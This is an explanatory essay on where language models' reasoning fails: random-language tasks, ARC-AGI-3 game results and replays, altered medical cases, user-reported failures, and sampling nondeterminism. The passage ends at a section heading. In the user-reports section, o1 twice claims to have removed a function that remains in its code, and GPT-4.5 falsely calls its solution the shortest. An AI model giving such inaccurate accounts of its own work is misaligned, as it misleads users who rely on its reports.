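People who invent puzzles may unintentionally make them resemble puzzles they know. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) avoided this in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* by choosing the tasks at random. Each task used a small artificial language whose strings consist of the letters a, b and c. A simple machine with three states defines the language. The machine reads a string one letter at a time, each letter determines which state it goes to next, and the final state determines whether the string belongs to the language.

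There are only 78,786 such machines, so some of these languages could have appeared in a model's training data. Random selection ensures only that the test doesn't favour those languages.

In one task, a 1 follows each letter if the string up to that point belongs to the language, and a 0 if it does not. If the language contains all strings with an even number of a's, "abca" appears as a0b0c0a1. The model received 30 letters with every mark except the last, which it had to supply. In another task, it received 30 strings from the language and had to complete a new string so that the result also belonged to the language.

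The researchers compared the models with n-gram predictors, among the simplest language models. A 4-gram predictor takes the last three symbols, finds earlier occurrences of the same three, and predicts the symbol that most often followed them. It uses only those three symbols as context and does not represent the rules of the language.

| | Missing mark | Completed string |
|---|---|---|
| 6-gram predictor | 93.5% | 91.7% |
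| 4-gram predictor | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 81.1% |
| Simple guessing | 68.9% | 53.3% |

The 4-gram predictor did better than every language model in the study on both tasks. The newest of those models, GPT-5, was released in August 2025, so the results don't cover models from 2026.

GPT-5 could do the task when the researchers told it that a three-state machine had produced the marks and asked it to reason step by step. It got 96.7 per cent right, about the same as a program that checks every possible machine. That program scored 96.4 per cent because the marks do not always determine the answer. GPT-5 did equally well when the researchers described the machine as a house whose rooms had red or green walls and were connected by portals. Neither description helped GPT-4o. On the string-completion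 task, the house description raised GPT-5's score to 87.5 per cent, still slightly below the 4-gram predictor's.

GPT-5 could apply the right kind of rule for the missing marks but didn't find it without help. Telling models the steps of a causal discovery method had a similar effect on the Corr2Cause test. Gupta and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. An n-gram predictor is built to rely on recent symbols, whereas a language model with an almost bare prompt has to allow for many kinds of pattern. Transformers trained from scratch on similar strings can do better than n-gram predictors, so the architecture is not the obstacle.

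### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released its third test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so players have to find out what the actions do, what the aim is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels that build on one another. A model's prompt contains little more than the statement that it is playing a game and should win.

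The games test causal learning as well as the ability to handle new tasks, because a player learns the rules by intervening, which means pressing a key and seeing what changes. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike each other, and treated two games as too alike if one short program could solve both.

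The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a model completes, the foundation calculates

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. This penalises trying actions at random until something works.

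Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first level, with twice as many actions as people need, scores 0.25 × 1/15, or about 1.7 per cent for the game. A model can therefore complete a level and still score near zero.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, because the foundation kept only the games that met that standard.

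No leading model scored more than 0.5 per cent at the launch. The grid format did not cause these low scores. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness, software that manages what a model receives and does, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without it. As with the random languages, a model could carry out a suitable strategy that someone else supplied, but the strategy didn't transfer.

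### What 160 replays showed

ARC-AGI-3 records every action, so researchers can see where a game went wrong. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) covers 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent on the semi-private games. For each public game, ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

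Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to work out what this meant for the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a picture. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the container, and by its sixth, that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

In other runs, the models mistook a new game for a familiar one. The goal of the game ls20 is to find the right combination of keys. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5's reasoning that "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". In Breakout, an old arcade game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. GPT-5.5 then identified an object in the middle of the screen as a possible ball.

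This was a reasonable first guess, and a player could easily test it by checking whether the supposed ball ever moved like one. But ARC Prize found that the models tended to build complete theories from such resemblances, and then wasted actions on controls that the game didn't have. GPT-5.5 scored zero on ls20. The error resembles those on altered riddles, except that here the models applied the wrong pattern because of a loose similarity in layout, not a match with a famous text.

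Winning a level did not always help either. In ka59, the player has to match shapes and push objects into place. Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly describing a click as teleporting the character. The game has a second character that the player can switch to, so a switch may have looked like a jump. The first level was easy enough that the mistake did no harm.

The false theory failed on the second level, which required pushing and matching. Opus 4.7 turned it into a rule to "click each target to fill it", kept clicking and never recovered, scoring 2.04 per cent on the game. The first level did not reveal the error because both the true theory and the false one led to a win, just as a record of rain and umbrellas appearing together does not show which causes the other. To tell the theories apart, Opus 4.7 would have needed to try an action for which they predicted different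 results.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to stick to one theory, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but didn't commit to the right one. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's explanations should be read with some caution because they don't come from the runs behind its score. It didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so the foundation had to run it in a separate mode that encouraged explanations.

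### How much was lost memory?

The official setup may have caused some of these failures. It carried a model's reply over to the next turn but discarded the hidden reasoning behind it. The model could therefore lose track of why it had made each move, which would make it hard to test a theory.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported testing this on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting preserved the model's reasoning between turns. The other, called compaction, summarised older parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of cd82, the game with the paint. In the official setup, no leading model had got past the first level.

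The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3 per cent with an official score of 7.8 per cent. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI says the score tripled, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. The article also quotes François Chollet, who designed the tests, as saying that it is fair to use general settings available to any customer, but not a harness that was built for ARC-AGI-3 or contains knowledge of its format.

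The cd82 result shows that an apparent failure to understand cause and effect can come partly from a poor record of what has happened. It doesn't show how much better Opus 4.7 would have done with a better memory. In ka59, Opus 4.7 carried its false theory from one level to the next, so forgetting was not the main problem in that game.

### From under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent

Scores in the official setup rose quickly during 2026. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July result, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the latest score.

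| Model | Date | Score in the official setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | By May | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The official setup, now called the Standard harness, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a second setup, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, 37 points higher than with the Standard harness. Both scores come from the same model on the same private games, so the difference reflects how Astra kept track of a game rather than whether it could work out the rules.

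The results at different levels of reasoning effort support this, because extra effort made a large difference only when the model had to rely on its own notes. With the Standard harness, where it had to do so, Astra scored 35.2 per cent at the lowest setting, "none", and 62.7 per cent at the highest. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even at "none".

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average, so it did not win by trying everything. The foundation had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

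### The rules Astra wrote for itself

Astra kept track of its games in notes. In s5i5, the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, which Astra referred to by their colour numbers. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan to lengthen mechanism 8, retract mechanism 10 and then shorten mechanism 8. Another, "rotate=(49,18)", records which cell to click to rotate something. In a different game, Astra noted the turn, the character's position, and that the character was carrying nothing and facing west.

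Nobody had given Astra this notation. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and compact. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

Notes like these have the form of a causal model, because they link each action to its effect and let the player plan a sequence before trying it. Opus 4.7 also linked an action to an effect in ka59, but it got the link wrong and didn't correct it. In a separate test, Astra could run code. For a game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A similar check could have exposed the error in Opus 4.7's teleporting theory.

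The foundation chose these examples, and a model's written notes do not always fully record how it reaches its decisions. The small number of actions is stronger evidence, because a model without a good internal account of what each action does would find it hard to use fewer actions than the median person on almost every level of an unfamiliar game.

### What the reversal refutes

In its March paper, the foundation argued that current models' reasoning still depended on what they knew about a domain. The Decoder suggested in May that the replays would support critics who say that language models only combine learned patterns and do not build causal models of the world. The scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were consistent with both views.

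Astra's result refutes the strong version of that claim, that no language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar system and use them to reach a goal. The May analysis may still be right about GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but their errors were not a permanent limit of language models, and those replays are out of date as evidence about the strongest models.

It is less certain how far the new ability extends, because developers may have trained their models on similar games. Opus 5 was the first model developed after the format became public, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic hasn't explained its improvement. The article cites results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than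 Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning sees this as a sign of training on that type of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replies that one bad result may be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games even though Opus 4.8's total was much lower. Ning has since said that Opus 5 did improve more broadly, but by less. There are too few unusual puzzles to rule out either explanation.

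Astra had to discover the rules of each private game by acting, so it could not have succeeded by recitation, even if it had trained heavily on similar games. Similarly, the small network that learned to experiment by imitating an expert then found a causal link that was absent from its training. Training on similar games could still explain why a model is good at exploring grid games in particular. Results on several private tests with very different formats would show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of unfamiliar problem.

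### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single trial can establish a rule. A doctor who gives a drug to one patient learns much less, because that patient might have recovered anyway and another may respond differently. A player can also undo a move or restart a level, while many real-world actions can't be undone.

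Because the game has a fixed goal, players eventually find out whether they have understood it. A chatbot that is asked whether to walk to the car wash answers once, and gets no feedback if its advice would leave the car at home. Astra's score shows that it can learn rules by trial and error, which is different from using the right fact on the first attempt.

ARC-AGI-3's designers also left out language and cultural knowledge, which mislead models on other tests. Altered riddles are difficult because their wording is so familiar, so a model could master every ARC-AGI-3 game and still give the usual answer to a famous riddle in which someone has changed one word. Testing Astra on altered riddles and minimal pairs would show whether it makes this mistake.

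## Studies in medicine and reports from everyday use

In medicine, an answer that ignores an unusual detail can harm a patient. Three studies from 2025 and one from 2026 tested whether models also give the usual answer to unusual medical cases. All four used written cases rather than real patients. Users' reports come from real use, but under uncontrolled conditions.

### Parents who have already agreed

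In 2025 Shelly Soffer and colleagues tested several commercial models on altered puzzles and altered cases from medical ethics. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work, the puzzles included the surgeon riddle. In the original, a car accident injures a boy and his father, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying he is "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people often miss because they expect surgeons to be men. The altered version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

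Another case came from a well-known dilemma in which a child will die without a blood transfusion and the parents refuse it on religious grounds. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the parents, as if they had refused.

The familiar cues here are the parents' religion and the transfusion. Texts that mention both are usually about parents who refuse the transfusion and whether doctors may treat the child anyway. In the altered case the parents consent, so there is no refusal to override and the doctors should simply give the blood. A doctor who followed the models' advice might call the hospital's lawyers or apply for a court order, which could delay the transfusion and turn cooperative parents against the staff. A doctor who had just spoken to the parents would probably notice the mistake, but someone working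 only from the model's summary might not.

A model might take the altered riddle for a misquotation, but that explanation is much less plausible for the transfusion case, because a doctor who reports that the parents have consented almost certainly means it. Mount Sinai's account refers to "some" and "many" models without giving numbers.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes versions of the surgeon riddle in which the dead parent is the mother, or in which the text stresses that the surgeon is male. Models still answered "mother". The paper compares this to the Moses illusion, in which many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Like Studdiford and Lupyan, the paper warns against treating such failures as proof that models cannot reason. But advice to override parents who have agreed is just as bad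 even if people make similar mistakes.

### When the right option disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of these questions.

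| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the article's text and table differ on which of them lost how much. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. But the original only requires a model to pick the best option on the list, while the altered version requires it to decide that even the best remaining option is not good enough. Doctors might find that harder too, but the study didn't test any. The drop shows that the original scores overstate how well these models would do on a slightly different exam, though some of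 the drop probably comes from the extra difficulty.

### Patients who don't fit the usual inference

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 new questions in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer. They wanted to provoke what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a habitual approach keeps someone from seeing a better one. To limit the role of missing knowledge, they kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate.

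One patient with no brain takes a drug that prevents blood clots. In medical texts, such drugs often lead to bleeding in the brain.

GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible because a recording of brain activity was abnormal. Kim and colleagues say that a bleed inside the skull is impossible in such a patient, which is slightly too strict, since bleeding can also start in the membranes that line the skull. This doesn't affect their expected answer, which is to find out more about the patient's history before considering treatment, because the patient may always have been this lethargic.

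In response to a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 gave the usual answer, which was to check the reading again. It supported this answer by claiming that special cuffs could measure blood pressure on the forehead. No such cuffs exist, but DeepSeek-R1 made the same claim. A false claim also supported the usual answer in the altered lion riddle.

Each model answered every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days between runs. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the models, with an average of 52 per cent, while five physicians averaged 66 per cent. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, the physicians averaged 36 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 per cent on those questions, about the same as it did on the other 80. This suggests that the model and the physicians often went wrong for different reasons.

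Kim and colleagues also used these 20 questions to check for flaws in the test. DeepSeek-R1 was usually right on nine and usually wrong on eight, and they argue that badly written questions would have produced more mixed results. But a mistake in the answer key would also make a competent test taker miss a question consistently. They also inspected the eight questions that both missed and found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence that the test is sound.

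The researchers acknowledge that they have not formally shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect and that doctors are unlikely to meet these cases. The test also has no ordinary versions of its questions, so a wrong answer could come from the misleading cue or from the model's general weakness in that area of medicine.

### Changing the symptoms that decide the diagnosis

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *MedEinst* and test newer models. They generated 5,383 pairs of patient accounts covering 49 diseases. The first account in each pair points to one disease. The second is the same, except that a language model replaced the symptoms that distinguish this disease from a close alternative with symptoms of that alternative. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1 per cent.

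The main measure is the trap rate:

trap rate = pairs with the first case right and the same diagnosis repeated / pairs with the first case right

The last column below follows from the published scores.

| Model | First case right | Of these, old diagnosis repeated | Of these, new diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% |
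| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21.4% |

The table gives little support for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more likely to fall into the trap. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate of the four mainly because it often switched to a third diagnosis that was also wrong. GPT-5 switched correctly about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it got both cases right in more pairs than any other model without extra software.

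The trap rate also measures more than attachment to a familiar diagnosis. The researchers chose first cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable, so a model could diagnose such a case correctly by luck or because it generally favours the correct disease. Such a model would often repeat the diagnosis in the second case because it can't tell the two diseases apart.

The researchers' check of the pairs suggests that something besides missing knowledge contributes to the errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether the new diagnosis fitted the second case, and each pair needed two votes. GPT-5 or Gemini, or both, must therefore have accepted the new diagnosis in every pair, although both models usually failed to reach it themselves. Approving a proposed diagnosis is easier than reaching one, but the result resembles the car-wash question, where a hint was enough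 for a model to correct itself. In more than 35 per cent of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the deciding symptoms.

A Qwen model's trap rate fell from 43.5 to 33.8 per cent when it used software that had been trained on similar pairs and made the model weigh the evidence for each disease. Its accuracy on the first cases rose much more, from 40.3 to 69.5 per cent, so most of the benefit was better diagnosis in general.

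Doctors use the term anchoring for letting early information outweigh later evidence. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes on Performance* illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who has epilepsy and collapses. A heart recording shows complete heart block, in which electrical signals no longer pass normally through the heart. A model that attributed the collapse to an epileptic seizure would leave a potentially fatal heart problem untreated.

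These four studies don't show how often such errors reach real patients. Kim and colleagues cite a large study of real emergency-room visits in which models gave poor recommendations, but those recommendations may have been poor for other reasons. Researchers could test for these errors by taking real records, changing one deciding fact in each, and comparing a model's advice on both versions. The newest models in the four studies date from 2025, though Fascendini and colleagues found similar errors on riddles in models from early 2026.

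### Failures that users reported

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025) collects failures from his own use of models and from other people's. Many of his examples come from writing fiction with Claude. In one story, federal agents with police powers had to investigate a haunted hospital, and Claude suggested that they pose as health and safety inspectors. Fictional characters often do this when they lack the authority to investigate, but these agents could have used their police powers. Claude dropped the idea when Sotala pointed this out.

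Another story took place on a planet where most people were hundreds of years old. Sotala wrote a scene about a character in her teens or early twenties, and Claude repeatedly gave her "decades" or "centuries" of experience. The misleading pattern came from the earlier conversation about the planet, not from a famous text.

Sotala also gave five models a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three gaps on a three-by-three grid, and asked for the shortest solution. All five made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 claimed that its 30-move solution was the shortest, but the puzzle can be solved in 15 moves. No solution can be shorter, because the pieces have to travel at least 15 squares in total. When Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable method. Given the same puzzle next, it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude had the knowledge it needed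 but had not used it when asked directly for the solution.

One reader tried the puzzle by hand, using only text. He moved a piece onto an occupied square and forgot where others were, but he noticed these mistakes and found a 15-move solution. Tracking the board in text is evidently hard for people too, so the models' failure to catch their errors reveals more about them than the errors do.

The researcher Ben Goertzel told o1 that a function in its code was out of date. o1 twice returned code that still contained the function while claiming to have removed it, then suggested a replacement that did not exist. Goertzel thought that o1 had not been trained on the newer version of the software. That would explain why it failed to give the correct replacement, but not why it claimed to have removed a function that was still in its code.

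Later models solved some of these problems. The reader who tried the puzzle by hand reported that o3 solved it by writing a search program. Sotala had found that GPT models up to GPT-4o could not reliably follow an instruction to ask only one question at a time, but GPT-4.5 seemed to follow it in one brief test. He was at first about 70 per cent confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but lowered this to at most 30 per cent after discussion with readers.

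Sotala wrote in advance that success on his examples would not change his mind, because developers could train models on them. That is a sensible precaution for published examples, but if only failures count as evidence, no result can weaken the argument. Success on new, private tasks should count, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are evidence of that kind.

### What case reports leave out

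A case report can show that a failure occurs and what form it takes. For example, the story about the agents shows that a model can follow a familiar plot instead of a fact in the prompt. The story cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counted the sensible suggestions.

Popular models also answer so many questions that even rare errors can fill a collection of failures. If people ask a model ten million questions a day and it answers one in a thousand absurdly, it gives 10,000 absurd answers a day. A model ten times as reliable would still give 1,000, and someone looking for 20 good examples might notice no difference.

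Running each model only once per prompt can make a newer model look better than an older one when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail any given prompt in a fifth of their runs, purely by chance. Someone tries the older model once on 100 prompts, keeps the 20 it fails, and runs the newer model once on those. The newer model will get about 16 right and look like a great improvement. The report that o3 solved the sliding puzzle has a similar weakness, although a working search program is better evidence than a lucky guess.

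A report is more useful if it gives the model's version, the full prompt and the number of attempts, including successful ones. To estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice, a hospital would need to review a random sample of the model's answers, since staff may report only the mistakes they notice.

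## Repeated sampling: telling a systematic failure from a random glitch

A user who reports one absurd answer usually hasn't checked whether the model would give it again. Chance affects which words a model writes, and the computers that run it can malfunction. Either can cause errors unrelated to unfamiliar questions or causal reasoning.

### Chance, rare tokens and rounding

For every token that could come next, a model calculates a raw score z. The temperature T controls how these scores become probabilities:

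p(token) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens matter and the right one scores 2 points more than the wrong one. At T = 1, the model picks the wrong token about 12 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5 this falls to about 2 per cent, and at T = 0 it never happens. An error that disappears at a low temperature therefore probably came from sampling chance.

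Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, tested three open models on 240 short arithmetic problems at several temperatures. Mixtral got 30.4 per cent right at temperature 0 and 30.3 per cent at temperature 1, while a small Qwen model got 11.7 and 12.1 per cent. Removing random sampling, as temperature 0 does, barely changed these two models' accuracy, so chance was not the main reason for their errors. The third model, OLMoE, had no post-training, and its accuracy fell from 5.8 to 3.8 per cent as the temperature rose.

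Rare tokens can also trigger odd output. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 could not repeat certain strings, some of them Reddit usernames, and replied with unrelated words or insults. The likely cause is that developers built the model's token list from one collection of text and trained the model on another, which hardly contained those strings. Such errors look random but can recur whenever the token appears, so asking again may not reveal them. Spelling the string differently should reveal them, because the model then receives different tokens.

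The same prompt often returns different text even at temperature 0, where the output should in principle be identical. This happens because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. The order of the additions can therefore change a token's score slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks and all the text after it.

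A language model's answer can depend on how busy the server is, because servers handle several users' requests in one batch and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Many engineers blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test of this idea in which repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. The result for a row of numbers did change when the researchers processed it together with other rows instead of alone.

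A summary on OpenAI's community forum reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions with standard software, but 1,000 identical ones after researchers made the calculations independent of batch size. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have adopted the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

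### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs that overlapped in time.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but on 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two.

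The second bug was a faulty setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers undid the change that caused it and added tests for unexpected characters.

The third bug was the hardest to trace. The software chooses each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones, but a fault in a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) sometimes left the most probable token off the list. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers reduced the problem to a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on Google's AI chips. The fault had gone unnoticed until they removed an earlier workaround that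 was hiding it.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Asking again could also mislead users, because once a request had gone to the wrong type of server, later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too. A user who got several bad answers in a row could conclude that the model itself was failing systematically. Trying another provider would have helped, since the first bug affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Google Cloud.

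These faults can make an answer worse, but there is no reason to expect them to favour a familiar answer over the right one. They are therefore a poor explanation for why 33 models recommended walking to the car wash in all ten of Wunderlich's runs.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

If you ask a model the same question many times, you can measure how consistent its errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard formula from statistics:

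error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate these by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the sampling and, in some tests, the examples in the prompt. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

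error-incoherence = variance / error

At 0, the model always gives the same wrong answer. At 1, its average answer is right and all the error is scatter.

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, of which A is correct. Both are right in 40 per cent of their runs:

| | A (correct) | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
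| Second model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

To get these figures, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others (a "one-hot" list), so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The first model's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Its squared distance from A is

bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72

For one-hot answers, the variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared averages:

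variance = 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48

For the second model, bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 and variance = 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72. Both models have a total error of 1.2, so neither accuracy nor total error distinguishes them.

Majority voting, which means running the model many times and taking the most common answer, separates systematic failures from random ones. With 101 runs, the vote is right only about 2 per cent of the time for the first model, because B nearly always wins. It is right about 99 per cent of the time for the second model, because the wrong answers split their votes three ways. Voting therefore corrects scattered errors but makes a consistent error more frequent. Kimi K2 Thinking, which correctly chose to drive to the car wash in two runs out of ten, would almost never do so after a vote.

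Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged the probabilities from repeated runs of OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Averaging E runs cut the variance to about 1/E of its original size but left the bias unchanged.

High variance can come from a lasting cause, such as a missing fact, rather than a random glitch. If a model lacks a fact and guesses evenly among the four options, its answers change from run to run, and its bias² and variance are both 0.75.

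The measure can also be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose a model is right in 90 per cent of its runs and chooses B in the rest. Its bias² is 0.02 and its variance 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 0.9, even though it makes the same mistake each time. Checking the wrong answers as well as the ratio would reveal this. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a different version of the formula, based on the probabilities models gave each option, but they report similar patterns with squared error.

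### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. The researchers therefore compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter runs, although both groups were about equally accurate. Raising the amount of reasoning in the models' settings slightly lowered error-incoherence, except for Sonnet 4.

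Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error that came from variance. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors from bias and from variance both fell. Variance's share of the error shrank on easy questions and grew on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

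In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that the paper's abstract stresses the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, even though error-incoherence stayed the same or fell in most of the experiments on size. RobertM also points out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the error is. A model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would count as very incoherent even if it rarely failed.

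The researchers conceded in their replies that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In the revised summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between coherence and model intelligence as inconsistent and call their finding about long tasks the most robust.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions that finding, arguing that the comparison within questions may reflect the questions and not the models. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can be found for nearly all of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers whichever model was used. This weakens the claim that longer reasoning makes a model erratic, but the correlation can still help someone decide whether to run a long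 task more than once.

These tests also used hard questions, from GPQA, whereas most of the questions on which models misapply a familiar pattern are easy but misleading, like altered riddles. In Fascendini and colleagues' study, most of the errors on altered riddles were of the same kind, with the model looking for a trick that wasn't there. Long reasoning on hard problems may well produce scattered errors, but that doesn't mean absurd answers to easy questions are random.

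### Two versions of the same mortgage case

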